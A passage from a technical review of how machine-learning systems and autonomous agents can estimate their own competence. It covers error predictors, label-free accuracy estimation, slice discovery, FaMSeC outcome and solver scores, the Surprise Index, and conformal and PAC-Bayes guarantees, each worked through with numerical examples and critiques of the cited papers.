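This comparison holds only if both figures refer to the same images. Allen attributes both to "the testing data set", but the caption of the chart showing the predictor's results uses "validation data set". Allen introduces that chart as the test result, so the two terms probably refer to the same images.

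Even so, a predictor that loses to a constant answer may still be useful. Suppose the classifier is right on 690 of 1,000 test images and wrong on 310. If the predictor flags x of the 310 errors and raises y false alarms, it is right 690 − y + x times. That total is 680 whenever y is x + 10, and x can be anything from 0 to 310. The last column uses the penalties from the earlier example, 10 points for each wrong answer accepted and 2 for each image handed to a person.

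| Errors flagged (of 310) | False alarms (of 690) | Predictor's accuracy | Error rate among accepted images | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 68% | 31% | 3,120 |
| 100 | 110 | 68% | 27% | 2,520 |
| 200 | 210 | 68% | 19% | 1,920 |
| 310 | 320 | 68% | 0% | 1,260 |

Accepting every image would cost 3,100 points, and handing every image to a person would cost 2,000. The predictors in the first and last rows have the same accuracy, but the first is worse than having no predictor and the last is very good. At these costs, MindfuL's predictor would have to catch at least 187 of the 310 errors to do better than handing over every image.

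The flags would also be informative well before that point. A predictor that flagged images at random would score 68% only if it flagged about 26 of the 1,000. If MindfuL flagged many more than that, its flags picked out errors better than chance. It may not have flagged that many, because it learned from images on which 96% of the answers were right, and models trained on such lopsided data often flag very little.

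A better test would compare the predictor's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, with the AUROC of the classifier's own confidence score. The classifier's output was the predictor's most influential input, so the 68% doesn't show how much the topics added.

Another weakness of the training method is that MindfuL learned about the classifier's mistakes from only 2,083 examples, all from the images used to train the classifier. If the classifier was overtrained, as Allen suspects, these examples are too few and may differ from the mistakes it makes on new images. Engineers could avoid this by holding back some images from the classifier's training and training the predictor on those.

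*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a later version of MindfuL, also paid for by the program. In Allen's version, the topics summarized whatever was in the pictures, whether or not it affected the classifier. The later version also used measurements of strategy and performance when learning the topics. Planer and Sierchio say this gave a much more useful set of conditions, and the new version scored far higher on the program's own measures. It also used mismatches between conditions and strategies. If dark images usually go with one strategy, and a dark image produces a strategy seen only in sunshine, the classifier is probably handling that image badly. The team still measured the classifier's competence on its training images.

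### Estimating accuracy without labels

A table of accuracy by condition is a simpler alternative to topic models and Shapley values. Allen's team had driven the robot along roughly the same route in ten simulated settings, including night and lava, and had the correct label for every image. They could have given an operator the classifier's accuracy in each setting, listed under names that anyone can understand. MindfuL's topics are worth the extra complexity if they predict errors that this table misses, but the dissertation doesn't compare the two.

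A system can also use the table to estimate its performance in a new place without new labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reviews methods for doing this, including importance weighting, which gives more weight to old test cases that resemble the new ones. For the rainy city in December, this lowers the estimate for the camera model from 96% to 79%. The method assumes that the right answer depends on the image in the same way as before. It also needs old cases that resemble the new ones, and there may have been none for the new obstacles in Allen's test.

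According to the review, researchers have mostly studied these methods under strong assumptions about where a change comes from, although changes in the population and faults in the data can occur together. MindfuL's count of similar experiences doesn't distinguish between the two either. It falls both when the camera comes loose, which requires a repair, and when the robot enters an unfamiliar landscape, which requires a different route.

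Other methods use the classifier's own scores. The simplest, average confidence, takes the mean score on a new batch of images as the estimated accuracy, so a mean of 0.85 gives an estimate of 85%. This works if the scores are calibrated on the new batch, but after a shift they often aren't. *Average thresholded confidence* is a small improvement. Engineers use labeled images to find a cutoff where the share of scores below it equals the error rate. The share of scores below that cutoff in the new batch is then the estimated error rate.

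*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with an optimal-transport method as ways to estimate a detector's error rate. Roughly, the latter measures how far the detector's predictions on new data lie from the mix of labels in its training data. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, and they held up better than those from average confidence as the detector's mix of predicted labels drifted.

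All of these methods rely on the model being examined, which may be confidently wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and their captions. The paper's method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's scores to match the spread of the original model's, then blends the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about an image. FRAP counts an image as a probable error if the original model's prediction agrees too little with the blend, using a cutoff again set from labeled images.

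Across 18 datasets, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average. The best rival, which used only the original model's outputs, was off by 6.72. FRAP was the most accurate method on 6 of the 18 datasets. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, FRAP's average error rose to 7.32 points. They call the improvement "consistent and substantial", but by these numbers FRAP tied with the best older method.

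An error of six or seven points is small next to the 27-point gap between 96% and 69% for MindfuL's classifier. The images and networks are different, so this is only a rough indication that an easily computed estimate for the whole batch might have warned an operator that something was wrong. It would not have shown which images to distrust or why. Engineers could partly address this by making a separate estimate for each group of images that share a prominent topic.

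A few new labels can also help a lot. Suppose a performance predictor estimates that a classifier is 90% accurate on 10,000 unlabeled images. On 200 images that someone has checked, it estimates 88%, but the classifier's actual accuracy is 70%. Subtracting the 18-point excess from 90% gives 72%. Prediction-powered inference is based on this correction, which works even with a poor predictor, although the margin of error is then wider. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to true positive rates, false positive rates and the area under the curve, including cases where the distribution has shifted. Allen's test lacked these figures. A robot with a laser rangefinder beside its camera could collect the labels itself.

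### Finding the groups that fail

Estimates for a whole batch don't reveal conditions that nobody has named. A separate line of research, slice discovery, starts from the errors and looks for what they have in common. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition. A subgroup S is an error slice if

E[ℓ(u) | u ∈ S] − E[ℓ(u)] > τ

where ℓ(u) is the loss on case u and τ is a threshold that the researcher picks. In the earlier example of day and night images, the error rate was 30% at night and 10% overall, so "night" is an error slice for any τ below 20 points.

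The paper criticizes this definition because membership is all or nothing, which makes the result sensitive to noise, so it instead checks whether errors increase steadily as a condition is more strongly met. MindfuL's topics would suit this check because each image has a proportion of each topic. An engineer could sort the images by their share of the "dark" topic and see whether the error rate rises with that share, without a predictor or Shapley values.

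*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods. GEORGE and Spotlight look for groups of failures among a network's internal features but don't explain them. Domino uses CLIP to group similar mistakes, then finds a phrase that fits each group. Konforti and colleagues object that the phrase comes from an outside model and may have little to do with why the network failed. The same objection applies to MindfuL's original topics, which came from ORB's patches and not from the classifier.

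*CB-SLICE* works on a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a picture of a mole, and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. The method takes the held-back images that the network got wrong and finds the concepts that would change the answer most if altered. It then clusters the errors by their scores on these concepts and names each cluster after the concepts that most determine membership. The paper reports that the method recovers known biases better than earlier methods.

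The explanation is closer to the cause than a borrowed phrase, since the diagnosis depends on the concepts. But training the network requires concept labels, so the method can't be added to an ordinary classifier such as the robot's. The paper claims at one point that systematic errors "must" originate in the concept predictions, which is too strong, because the second stage can draw the wrong conclusion from correct concepts, or the list of concepts may lack the one that matters.

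Slice discovery selects conditions for their relevance to performance, whereas Allen's version of MindfuL required a later step to determine which of its topics mattered. But slice discovery needs labeled errors, and searching many candidate groups will produce false discoveries. If 100 subgroups have no real performance problem, testing each at the usual 5% significance level will flag about five as failures, so any discovery needs to be confirmed on new images.

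Most of these methods can find only the failures present in their test images. *FailureAtlas* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that such test sets cover some conditions thinly and make it hard to isolate the factor responsible for a failure. The paper studies programs that generate pictures from text, which researchers can test for a suspected weakness by writing new prompts. Researchers can also create new test cases in a simulator. MindfuL's team could have kept the robot's route, the obstacles and the camera fixed, changed only the rain, and measured how many more mistakes the classifier made.

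## How can an agent estimate its chance of completing a task?

MindfuL estimated whether a classifier was right about one image, but a supervisor deciding whether to send out a robot needs to know whether it will finish the job. An agent, meaning the software that chooses a machine's actions, can estimate its chance of finishing by simulating the task many times and looking at the results. The estimate depends on what counts as a good result and how closely the simulation resembles the world.

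### A truckload of doughnuts

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) explains its method with the example of an autonomous truck that has to deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it and steal them. Before each trip, a human dispatcher who doesn't know how the truck's software works decides whether to let it go.

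They describe the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical form for a series of decisions with uncertain results. It has four parts:

- **States** are the situations the agent can be in. Here a state is the truck's position together with the gang's, so a network with 13 intersections has 13 × 13 = 169 states.
- **Actions** are the agent's options. The truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay where it is.
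- **Transitions**, P(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities of each next state s′ after action a in state s. In some of the tests the truck reached the intersection it was aiming for with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise ended up at a different neighboring one.
- **Rewards** are numbers that express what people want. The truck gets +1,000 for reaching its destination, −1,000 if the gang catches it, and −100 for every other time step.

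"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the truck got there. The value of a policy in state s is the expected sum of the rewards that follow:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1,000 five steps away counts as 590.

A solver is a program that looks for the policy with the highest value. Value iteration, an exact method, goes through every state and action repeatedly until the values barely change. This is easy with 169 states but impossible for many real problems, so engineers often use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current state and chooses the action that did best in those simulations. In the simplest version of the example, the truck always knows where the gang is. Planning is harder if the truck has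 to infer the gang's position from roadside sensors, but the way to estimate its chance of success is the same.

### Five factors

Israelsen and colleagues' framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), gives a separate confidence figure for each of five factors, because a single figure would not show why a task might go badly.

| Factor | What it measures | What would lower it for the truck |
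|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet the competence standard | The dispatcher adds a distant stop on the way |
| Solver quality | How good the agent's planning is, compared with a better planner | The planner has time for fewer simulations |
| Model quality | How well the MDP matches the real world | The MDP divides space and time more coarsely |
| Alignment with user intent | How well the MDP captures what the person wants | Software misinterprets the dispatcher's instructions |
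| Past experience | Results on the same or similar tasks | Earlier trips on these roads went badly |

Competence is judged against a competence standard, a level of result set by a person or rule. The paper shows how to compute only outcome assessment and solver quality. For model quality, it proposes testing whether logs of real trips fit the MDP's predictions, but a truck has no such logs before its first trip on a new network. Alignment with user intent is harder still because it requires checking both that the rewards match the person's preferences and that the states include everything the person cares about. The paper identifies no method for the second check.

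### Outcome assessment, step by step

The agent first simulates the trip many times with its own policy and adds up the undiscounted rewards from each run. Suppose that ten invented runs give these totals:

- seven deliveries: 700, 600, 600, 500, 400, 300 and 200
- three captures: −1,200, −1,300 and −1,500

The first delivery took three steps at −100 each before the reward of 1,000, and the first capture came after two such steps.

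Next, the dispatcher or a designer sets a target z*. With a target of 0, the truck has to deliver within ten steps without getting caught. The method then averages the margins above the target and the margins below it:

UPM = (1/N) Σ max(zᵢ − z*, 0) = 3,300/10 = 330

LPM = (1/N) Σ max(z* − zᵢ, 0) = 4,000/10 = 400

Here zᵢ is the total reward from run i and N is the number of runs. UPM and LPM stand for upper and lower partial moment, measures that come from the analysis of financial returns. Their ratio, 330/400, is 0.825. It can be anything from zero to infinity, so the last step maps it to a score between −1 and 1:

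I_O = 2 / (1 + (UPM/LPM)^(−k)) − 1

The constant k sets how steeply the score changes. With k = 1, the formula simplifies to (UPM − LPM)/(UPM + LPM), which for the ten runs is −70/730, or about −0.10.

The truck delivers the doughnuts in seven runs out of ten but still gets a slightly negative score, because the captures subtract more from the score than the deliveries add. A simpler version, the Omega ratio, divides the share of runs that meet the target by the share that miss it, ignoring the size of the margins. This gives 7/3, which the same formula converts to 0.40. A dispatcher would probably find "7 in 10" easier to understand than either score, but that figure counts a stolen load and a late one as equal failures.

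How much the margins add depends on whether the rewards reflect real consequences. If the engineers had set the penalty for capture at 500 instead of 1,000, the same ten trips would have scored 0.14 rather than a negative number, though the truck would be no more competent. Israelsen and colleagues note that they chose the reward values arbitrarily for illustration, and that designers generally adjust rewards until the agent behaves as they want.

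This is one of their reasons for not using the policy's value V as a measure of competence. Another is that V is an average, which hides the spread of results and the worst cases. Their own score only partly escapes this objection. UPM minus LPM is always the average result minus the target, so when k = 1 the score is

I_O = (average result − z*) / (average distance from z*)

Its sign therefore depends only on the average. Two very different jobs can also get the same score. A job that brings +100 nine times in ten and −450 once scores 0.33, and so does a job that brings −100 nine times in ten and +1,800 once. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity and suggests remedies, including separate thresholds for gains and losses and calculating the score for a range of targets. With a target of 500, for example, the ten trips score −0.88, so the dispatcher can see that fast deliveries are unlikely.

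The score responds to the difficulty of the task. In a test on three road networks, the truck followed the best possible policy for 1,000 simulated trips on each. On the first network, the truck could not avoid capture, and the score showed no chance of success. The score was higher on the second, which had a few routes to the destination, and much higher on the third, which had several. Since the policy was already optimal, low scores were due to the roads and starting positions.

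### Solver quality

In another test on the third network, the easiest of the three, the outcome score was −1 because the solver had stopped before its policy settled, and every simulated trip ended with a total below zero. The score correctly forecast the results of that policy, but a dispatcher who saw only the score might think the road network was the cause.

Solver quality compares the truck's planner with a trusted planner that needs more computing time or memory than the truck has. Because the truck can't run the trusted planner before every trip, researchers ran it beforehand on 341 randomly generated road networks. They then trained two neural networks to predict the average and spread of the trusted planner's rewards on a new road network.

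The comparison uses the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the truck's planner has mean reward μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, the trusted planner has μ_t and σ_t, and both distributions are bell curves, then

H² = 1 − √(2σ_cσ_t/(σ_c² + σ_t²)) × exp(−(μ_c − μ_t)²/(4(σ_c² + σ_t²)))

M = ±H × √(|μ_c − μ_t| / range of rewards)

I_S = 2 / (1 + e^(−5M))

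M is positive if the truck's planner has the higher mean. The score is 1 if the two planners do equally well, and approaches 0 if the truck's planner is much worse and 2 if it is much better. The paper's printed equations reverse the sign and divide M by 5, which contradicts its explanation, so the versions here follow the explanation. Suppose the trusted planner averages 200 and the truck's planner averages −100, both with a standard deviation of 600, and rewards range over 4,000 points. H is then 0.175, M is −0.048 and the score is 0.88, so the truck's planner is a little worse.

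Bell curves fit these rewards poorly because the rewards cluster around "delivered" and "caught", with little in between. The paper concedes this but argues that the approximation is usually good enough.

Their tests varied how many steps ahead the tree search looked. On a network with 13 intersections, the trusted planner looked 9 steps ahead. Planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead were about as good, while those that looked only 1 to 3 ahead were much worse. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and only the planners that looked 22 and 28 ahead matched it. Those that looked 7 and 10 ahead did very badly, so a planner that is good enough on a small map can fail on a larger one. The planner that looked a single step ahead scored 0.83 on the large map, better than those that looked 4 to 19 ahead. They suggest that the planners in that range detected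 enough danger to hesitate, and lost points by loitering.

### Reassessing during the trip

A forecast made before departure can go out of date as soon as the roads change. The DARPA-funded study *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) addresses this by having the agent repeat the assessment when it sees something its model did not predict.

They build on Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA), a version of outcome assessment for results that people can rank but not easily price. Suppose the ranks are 1 for a stolen load, 2 for a late delivery, 3 for on time and 4 for early, and the dispatcher's minimum is 3. GOA uses the ratio

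Σ_{z ≥ z*} (z − z* + 1) P(z) / Σ_{z < z*} (z* − z) P(z)

where P(z) is the share of simulated runs with rank z. The added 1 ensures that a result exactly on target counts in the agent's favor. If the simulated shares are 30% stolen, 10% late, 40% on time and 20% early, the ratio is (0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2)/(0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) = 0.8/0.7, or 1.14. GOA maps this to a confidence value between 0 and 1, which software can translate into a phrase such as "likely" or "highly unlikely". Nobody has to invent reward values, but the ranks bring assumptions of their own. In this example, a stolen load counts as only twice as bad as a late one.

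To decide when to reassess, the agent uses the Surprise Index, the total probability of all outcomes that its model considered less likely than what it actually observed:

SI(e) = Σ p(e′), over all e′ with p(e′) < p(e)

Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.04 for seeing zero, one, two or three craters at this point in the trip. If the agent sees one crater, the index is 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15, and it carries on. If it sees two, the index is 0.04, below the 0.05 threshold, so it simulates the rest of the trip again from its current position and reports a new confidence value. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) presents the index as a way to tell whether a model fits the evidence poorly, since a rare event is generally hard to distinguish from one the model cannot account for.

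The least likely outcome always has an index of 0 under this definition, however probable it is, so the 0.05 threshold is not a false alarm rate. In the crater example, a correct model would trigger a reassessment 15% of the time. A false alarm wastes only computing time, though, because the new simulations should give roughly the old answer.

Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover that had to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a 50 × 50 grid. Craters damaged the rover, and hitting enough of them ended the mission. Dust zones, usually near craters, made its movements less predictable. The rover could see 10 squares in every direction. The researchers trained a driving policy for each goal with no obstacles present, so that the rover would not learn to avoid them.

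The experiment compared three ways for the rover to choose a goal, with 100 attempts per method in each of two environments. The rover either chose at random, chose the goal with the highest GOA confidence at the start and kept it, or started with that goal but could reassess and switch on the way (the event-triggered version). In the static environment, where the rover knew the location of every obstacle, both GOA versions made significantly more deliveries than random choice and did not differ significantly from each other. In the changing environment, the obstacles moved at step 10 without the rover's knowledge, and the event-triggered version did significantly better than both other methods.

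The reported test statistics imply that the method of choosing explained about 23% of the variation in results in each environment, a substantial effect. But the plain GOA rover could not change its choice even after it detected craters ahead, so some of the advantage in the changing environment must come from the ability to switch. A rover that reassessed at fixed intervals would have been a fairer comparison.

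The researchers later made such a comparison in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a 2024 journal article. They turned the Surprise Index into a measure of model quality, the third FaMSeC factor, and tried seven trigger thresholds in a detailed simulator. The robot had to reach a point within 60 seconds of driving. With higher thresholds, the robot reassessed more often and its confidence stayed closer to that of a robot that reassessed at every step, but it spent more time computing. A surprise check took 0.003 seconds on average, while a reassessment took 46 seconds. The 60-second limit covered only driving, so a single reassessment could take nearly as long as the drive.

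In tests on a real wheeled robot, the model-quality measure dropped as expected when the robot met sandbags or a cardboard box that its model did not include. The simulated tests, however, measured accuracy by agreement with more frequent assessments by the same simulator, not with how often the robot arrived on time.

### The agent's own model

The main weakness of all these scores is that the simulated runs come from the agent's own model of the task. Israelsen and colleagues give an example in which high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing trucks and instead ambush them at spots that are hard to escape. The truck's simulations would still contain only chases, so its confidence before departure would not change.

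Running more simulations gives an agent a more precise estimate of its success rate in simulation, which may differ from its success rate in the real world. In the 2024 article, each GOA assessment used ten runs, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a simulated success rate as low as 72% (the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval). An agent with more computing power could run 10,000 simulations and make that interval very narrow, but it would still apply only to the simulated success rate. By contrast, the 1,000 attempts that the first vehicle reported in DARPA's two-car example were evidence about actual roads.

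Israelsen and colleagues compare the risk that an agent overestimates its own competence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do a job badly overestimate how well they do it. They argue that their framework has two built-in safeguards. First, the factors can be checked against each other. Outcome assessment is only as reliable as solver quality, and both depend on model quality, so low model quality is a reason to doubt a high outcome score. Second, the competence standard is set from outside, so the agent can't lower it to suit itself.

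The paper acknowledges that this protection is limited, and I agree, because the first safeguard relies on a factor that the paper doesn't compute. The Surprise Index can supply that factor once the robot is moving, but the dispatcher has to decide before the truck leaves. An outside standard keeps the target fixed but doesn't make the forecast more accurate, so the paper also calls for comparing forecasts with actual results, for instance by the Brier score. Conlon's rover tests could not reveal the problem because the rover's model copied the environment's rules of movement exactly, so only its map could be wrong.

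Another method, assumption-alignment tracking, directly checks the assumptions behind the robot's design and estimates the probability of success from the results. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second estimate, of whether the first prediction is correct. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex agent depends on a huge number of assumptions, and that designers can't know beforehand which ones will matter.

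### Learning the simulator from data

For many robots, nobody has written down the transition probabilities. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, learned them from recorded behavior instead, under the same DARPA contract as Conlon's study. A learned model that predicts how a situation will develop after a series of actions is a world model. Theirs learns the joint probability of a whole future, which it builds up one step at a time:

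p(s₁, …, s_T | s₀, a₀, …, a_{T−1}) = Π_t p(s_{t+1} | s₀, …, s_t, a₀, …, a_t)

The model is a recurrent variational autoencoder. At each step it draws a random value and combines it with the current state, the action and a memory of earlier steps to predict the next state. Because the draws differ, repeated runs give a spread of outcomes. The agent observes the real world only at the start, and each prediction then becomes the input for the next. The researchers trained the model on trajectories with random actions, so it can work with any policy for the same machine.

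They tested it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing a ball to a target with a two-jointed arm. For each task they compared forecasts of success with outcomes in 1,000 trials, and did the same for two simpler models. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better).

| Task | Their model (memory and random draws) | Random draws, no memory | Memory, no random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
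| Pole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Pole, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Ball, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Ball, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Ball, hidden changes in arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

On the noisy pole task, both simpler models scored worse than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would get. A model without random draws can only forecast certain success or certain failure, so it gets the full penalty each time it is wrong. Memory helped most when the arm's strength varied but wasn't given to the model, probably because memory lets the model keep the arm weak or strong throughout a simulated run. The 0.060 in that row is a good score, but how good depends on how often the arm succeeds. If it succeeded 94% of the time, always forecasting 94% would do about as well.

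Because the model produces entire trajectories, researchers can use it to answer questions that nobody had in mind during training. From 100 simulated runs with one starting position, the researchers derived the statements "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds" and "4% chance of the ball reaching a speed greater than 0.8 m/s". These come close to what DARPA asked for, but they cover only expected performance. The researchers did not study which conditions affect the result and left that to future work.

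They also point out that their model captures only randomness in the environment, such as noisy motors, and not uncertainty from limited training data. More data reduces this uncertainty, but in unfamiliar conditions the model may simulate 100 confident and similar futures that are all wrong. The later *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) trains a world model to predict both what will happen next and the agent's competence at a task. This removes the need for a separate rule to score simulated runs, but the competence estimate is also learned, so someone has to check it against real results.

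Such checks are hardest for learned models. In the August 2025 journal version of their paper, Israelsen and colleagues note that established tests can compare logs with a model whose transition probabilities are written out. They describe the design of such tests as an open challenge for models that exist only as a simulator or a neural network.

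## Can a forecast of success come with a guarantee?

An agent's simulations show how it would perform in its own model of the world, which may be wrong. If engineers also have a record of real runs, they can use it to make a forecast that holds with a stated probability, without knowing how the agent works. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed this technique, called conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out its mathematics.

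### Ninety-nine past runs

Suppose a delivery robot has made 99 trips, and engineers recorded how many minutes it had to spare before its deadline each time. If the tenth-lowest result is 4 minutes, the next trip has a 90% probability of leaving at least 4 minutes to spare.

To prove this, we rank the new trip together with the old ones, from 1 (the worst) to 100 (the best). We assume that the 100 results are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new trip is then equally likely to have any rank. It falls below the tenth-lowest old trip only if its rank is between 1 and 10, which has probability 10/100.

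The argument needs results without ties, which is why it uses a continuous quantity such as time. With ties, the probability is at least 90%. In general, with n past runs and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the k-th lowest result, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. A 90% bound requires at least 9 runs, a 99% bound at least 99, and a 99.9% bound at least 999. With fewer runs, k is 0 and there is no bound.

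Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. Trips picked at random from a logbook, without picking any twice, are exchangeable but not independent. The assumption fails if the order matters. For example, if the robot's battery weakens every month, the newest trip is more likely than the others to be the worst.

### Correcting a forecaster

A bound of 4 minutes for every trip, long or short, isn't very informative. Engineers can improve on it by applying the ranking argument to a forecaster's errors, such as those of the simulator behind an outcome assessment. For each of the 99 real trips, they subtract the actual result from the forecast to get a shortfall. If the tenth-largest shortfall is 6 minutes and the simulator forecasts 15 minutes to spare tonight, the robot will have at least 9 minutes to spare with a probability of 90%.

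The bound holds even if the simulator is badly wrong, provided that nobody used the 99 trips to build the simulator. A bad simulator will have large shortfalls, which make the bound low. The 99 held-back trips are the calibration set, and the shortfall is a conformal score, which measures how badly a case fits the model's predictions.

The calibration trips also have to take place in the real world, because any result from simulated runs applies only to the simulator. For example, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) bounds a robot's probability of failure for any control policy, but it uses only simulated runs.

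For a classifier, the method gives a set of labels. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) scores each calibration image by 1 minus the softmax value of its true label. If the cutoff from the ranking is 0.95, the set for a new image includes every label with a softmax value of at least 0.05. For the earlier detector, which gave 0.90 to "person", 0.07 to "cyclist" and less than 0.05 to "bin", the set is "person" and "cyclist". Some robots ask a person for help when such a set contains more than one option.

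### A probability for the user's own target

Conformal prediction starts with a probability and returns a bound. An operator usually wants the reverse, which is the probability that the robot will meet a given target. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022), a DARPA-funded paper, inverts the method to estimate that probability. The user specifies a range for the total reward at the end of a task, and at every step the agent estimates the probability of finishing in that range. If the estimate drops below a threshold, the agent raises an alarm.

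The method needs a forecaster F̂(y | x), which gives the probability that the final result will be y or lower, given the current situation x. For each calibration run i, it computes αᵢ, the probability that the forecaster gave to a result no better than the one that occurred. The corrected forecast is

F_cal(y | x) = (number of runs with αᵢ < F̂(y | x)) / (n + 1) + 1/(2n + 2)

Suppose a customer wants the delivery robot to arrive between 0 and 30 minutes early. For tonight's trip, the forecaster gives a 20% chance of a result below 0 and a 95% chance of one below 30, so it forecasts a 75% chance of meeting the target. If the forecaster were calibrated, about 20 of the 99 past αs would be below 0.20. Suppose instead that 29 are below 0.20 and 92 are below 0.95. The corrected probabilities are then 0.295 and 0.925, which differ by 0.63. The method allows for an error of 1/(n + 1), here 0.01,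 either way and reports a probability of 62% to 64%.

The ranking argument again supplies the guarantee. The new run's α is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so for any β between 0 and 1,

β − 1/(2n + 2) < P(F_cal(y_new | x_new) ≤ β) ≤ β + 1/(2n + 2)

This guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the threshold in the formula is the run's own result, not a target that somebody chose. Suppose the forecaster wrongly gives night trips better chances than day trips. The correction never reverses the order of two forecasts, so night trips will still get chances at least as good as those of day trips, and the theorem will still hold.

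According to the listing in *Proceedings of AAAI FSS-22 Symposium* (2023), the original submission had an error in this theorem and gave the wrong guarantees for the inverted method. In the corrected version, the researchers state that the guarantee holds only on average, not for specific calibration runs, specific new runs or a specific target.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a small battle from the video game StarCraft II, a team of 5 to 20 units advanced on 5 to 10 opponents, who received a random number of reinforcements partway through. In the other, an agent had to keep an invasive tree, the tamarisk, out of a river network at low cost. For each task, the researchers used 2,500 runs to train the forecaster, 2,500 to calibrate it and 5,000 to test it, and repeated this with five random splits of the data.

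Intervals meant to contain 80% of results contained 80.3% in StarCraft and 79.9% in the tamarisk task. The predicted probabilities of meeting a target had an expected calibration error, averaged over all steps, of 1.3 percentage points in StarCraft and 0.4 in the tamarisk task.

These errors are small, but they are weak evidence that the estimates are useful. The researchers set the target as the middle 80% of the test results, so a forecaster that always answered "80%" would have had an error of about zero. The estimates varied, and many of those plotted for ten sample runs reached 0 or 1 by the end. But the researchers did not test how well the estimates separated successes from failures early on, when an alarm would be most useful. They also left a comparison with the uncorrected forecaster to future work, so the conformal step may have added very little. The guarantee covers one step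 at a time, while an operator watching for an alarm depends on all 57 steps of a StarCraft run.

### One calibration set

The 90% for the delivery robot is also an average over all the sets of 99 trips that the engineers might have recorded, but they have only one set. If trips are independent, the share of future trips that meet the bound from a given set follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For 46% of such sets, fewer than 90% of future trips will meet the bound.

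With 1,000 calibration runs, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, the share of future trips that meet the bound is usually between 88% and 92%. Engineers with only 99 runs can set the bound at the fifth-lowest trip instead of the tenth-lowest, which gives a 97% chance that at least 90% of future trips will meet it.

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) describes this variation as a basic weakness of conformal methods. The stricter rank easily corrects for it when runs are independent, but the paper's alternative also lets engineers train and certify a failure predictor on the same data. The predictor is a neural network that uses a robot's camera images to warn if the robot is about to fail.

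Their bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data:

expected error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

An error is either a missed failure or a false alarm. N is the number of training environments, such as rooms with different obstacles. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over networks, one fixed before training on these environments and one produced by that training. The penalty grows as training fits the predictor more closely to these environments. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 2.2 percentage points if KL is 0 and 5.5 if KL is 50.

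The test used a drone that had to avoid obstacles. The drone needed half a second to stop, so the warning had to come ten camera frames before a crash.

| Obstacles | Policy's crash rate (simulated) | Bound on predictor's error | Predictor's error (simulated) | Wrong predictions in real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed at random | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Some hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |

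With randomly placed obstacles, a predictor that never warned would be wrong 25.3% of the time, so a bound of 12.8% shows skill. In the real flights, the predictor caught all 11 crashes and raised three false alarms. That is encouraging, but with only 11 crashes, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% (95% Wilson interval).

In another test, a robot arm had to lift a mug. With a control policy of medium skill, 4 of 30 predictions were wrong, slightly more than the bound allowed. Farid's team suggests that the small number of trials and differences between simulated and real camera images may explain this. The guarantee covers only new environments from the same distribution as the training ones, and the training environments were simulated. (The National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Toyota Research Institute supported this work, and CAML had no part in it.)

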